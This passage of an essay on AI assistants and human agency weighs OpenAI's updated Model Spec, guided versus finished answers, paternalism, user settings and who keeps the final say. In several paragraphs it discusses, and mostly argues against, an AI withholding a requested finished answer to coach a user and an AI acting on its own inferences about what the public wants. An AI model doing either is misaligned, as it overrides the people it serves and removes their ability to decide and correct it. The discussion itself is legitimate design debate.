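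OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the guidance now rests on five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The update adds default behaviours to support this, along with guidance on using past conversations and stored memories to understand what people intend. A chatbot that remembered the trainee saying in March that she wanted to get better at statutes could offer to coach her in May, but the same memory could lead it to coach her on a day when she has no time.

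OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent, another of the five values, the foundation of its approach. If the trainee insists on a finished memo, a default about agency will presumably give way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The trainee's request is such a case, because two things she wants conflict and she has mentioned only one.

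Written rules also have to affect training, and a crude way to do this would be to give every guided answer a bonus. In the example, where finished answers lead by 0.62, a bonus of 0.5 would cut their share from 99.8% to about 77%, and a bonus of 0.7 would cut it to about 31%. Small changes in the bonus would change the share greatly, and the bonus would apply equally to people who want to learn and people who don't. A better signal would depend on who is asking and why. Sharma and colleagues suggest preference models that account for people's empowerment and long-term outcomes.

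Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. A good tutor doesn't write a pupil's essay, even if the pupil would prefer it, while a good secretary types a letter without trying to teach typing. Neither has to guess what the person would want after long reflection, because the role determines most of what they should do. This works well for a product with one job, such as a school's maths tutor. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which the same person may use as both a tutor and a secretary in the same chat window.

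### Paternalism and the user's own choice

The most serious objection to all these protections is that they are paternalistic. If a nurse asks a chatbot for a cover letter after a twelve-hour shift and it responds by asking what she thinks her strengths are, it is treating her like a child. Most people who prefer finished answers have good reasons. The most common reason workers gave Shao and colleagues for wanting a task automated was to free up time for more valuable work. Guided help also fails if people won't use it, as in the small study where most users of a Socratic chatbot disengaged.

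Paternalism can also defeat its own purpose, because an AI that decides a user ought to think for herself has made that decision for her. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its value judgements for theirs, even when this is meant to help. Anthropic's constitution describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, and warns against making too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants.

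The objection is strongest against refusing to help adults and weaker against a default they can change. A company has to choose some default, and always giving the finished answer is one. If the trainee can get the memo by asking a second time, a chatbot that first offers to go through the hardest clause with her delays her by a few seconds, though even that becomes a nuisance if it happens on every request. The objection has little force for a twelve-year-old, since adults already decide that she must learn long division.

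The simplest way to avoid paternalism is to let each user choose. A setting could offer finished answers, guided ones, or guided ones only for certain subjects, and she could change it at any time. In the example, the 35% who prefer guided answers could have them and the 65% could have finished ones, so nobody's preference would be lost by averaging.

The freedom to change the setting is also its weakness. A tired student can switch guidance off at midnight, and many people never change a default. Some will choose finished answers because they would otherwise fall behind others who do. Elster's earlier book *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) discusses one response, in which people bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. A student could choose a setting that takes 24 hours to switch off, so that a decision she made on a calmer day still holds the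 night before a deadline. The company would then be enforcing her earlier choice against her later one, which is easier to defend than enforcing its own view of what is good for her, though some people would still resent the delay.

User settings also can't satisfy a wish about how other people think. Someone who wants her future doctor to have learned to reason without AI can't get that by changing a setting on her own account. Medical training and licensing exams are better ways to meet that preference.

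### Wanting the right answer and wanting to decide

People can care about both the result of a decision and who makes it. A trainee writing a memo on what her department should do may want the memo to be correct, and may also want to work out the recommendation herself. An AI that could predict exactly what she would recommend after a week of thought, and wrote that, would satisfy her first wish but defeat her second, so making an AI's predictions more accurate would not protect the second.

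Designers could in principle build an AI that considers both a person's wish for a correct result and her wish to think for herself. Suppose a trainee values a correct memo that she reasoned through herself at 10 points, a correct memo from the AI at 7, and a wrong memo of her own at 4. The AI's memos are always correct, and her chance of getting it right is *p*. Writing the memo herself is then worth 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than 7 whenever *p* is above one half. An AI using these values would leave the memo to her in those cases. If she cared only about the result, it would always write the memo.

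But someone has to estimate the three values and her chance of success, and if the AI makes those estimates, it is choosing when she gets to decide for herself. She could avoid this by telling it which tasks are hers, as she might tell a human assistant never to answer letters from her mother.

The same problem arises for a whole country. A public that rejects giving AI the final say on decisions such as parole could consistently authorise an AI to work out what the public wants if the AI only advises. For example, a school board might have an AI read 50,000 public comments on chatbots in classrooms and summarise what parents seem to want, then debate the question and vote. The board would treat the summary as a guess and make the decision itself, and voters could replace the board.

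An AI that acts on its own inferences is much harder to authorise. Suppose it concludes that Americans would accept parole decisions made by AI if they were better informed, and parole boards are then bound by that conclusion. The AI would have had the final say on whether AI should make these decisions. People who object on principle to AI having the final say can't authorise this without giving up the principle. People who object only because AI makes mistakes could consistently authorise it, but they would need to trust the AI's account of their wishes more than its judgement of prisoners. That seems the wrong way round, because people can see that a parole decision was a mistake when the prisoner reoffends, but nobody can observe what the public would have wanted after an ideal amount of thought.

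A defender of idealised wishes could reply that an AI that understood people would see that they want the final say and leave it to them. Yudkowsky himself wanted humanity to stay in charge of its own destiny. But people would then keep the final say only as long as the AI concluded that they wanted it. They could let an AI infer their wishes and still keep the final say if their actual objections always overrode its inferences, even when it inferred that they would drop an objection after thinking longer.

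OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. Models should follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, in that order of priority, even when some people would disagree with the result. OpenAI cites human autonomy as one reason for this rule, which stops a model from acting on its own theory of what humanity wants. But OpenAI's own instructions come first, and the public has no place in the order except as users.

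The power to overrule an AI can become useless if people lose the ability to tell when it is wrong. A school board that reads only an AI's summary of comments has no way to notice that the summary left out the parents who want chatbots banned. Each member could read a hundred randomly chosen comments before seeing the summary.
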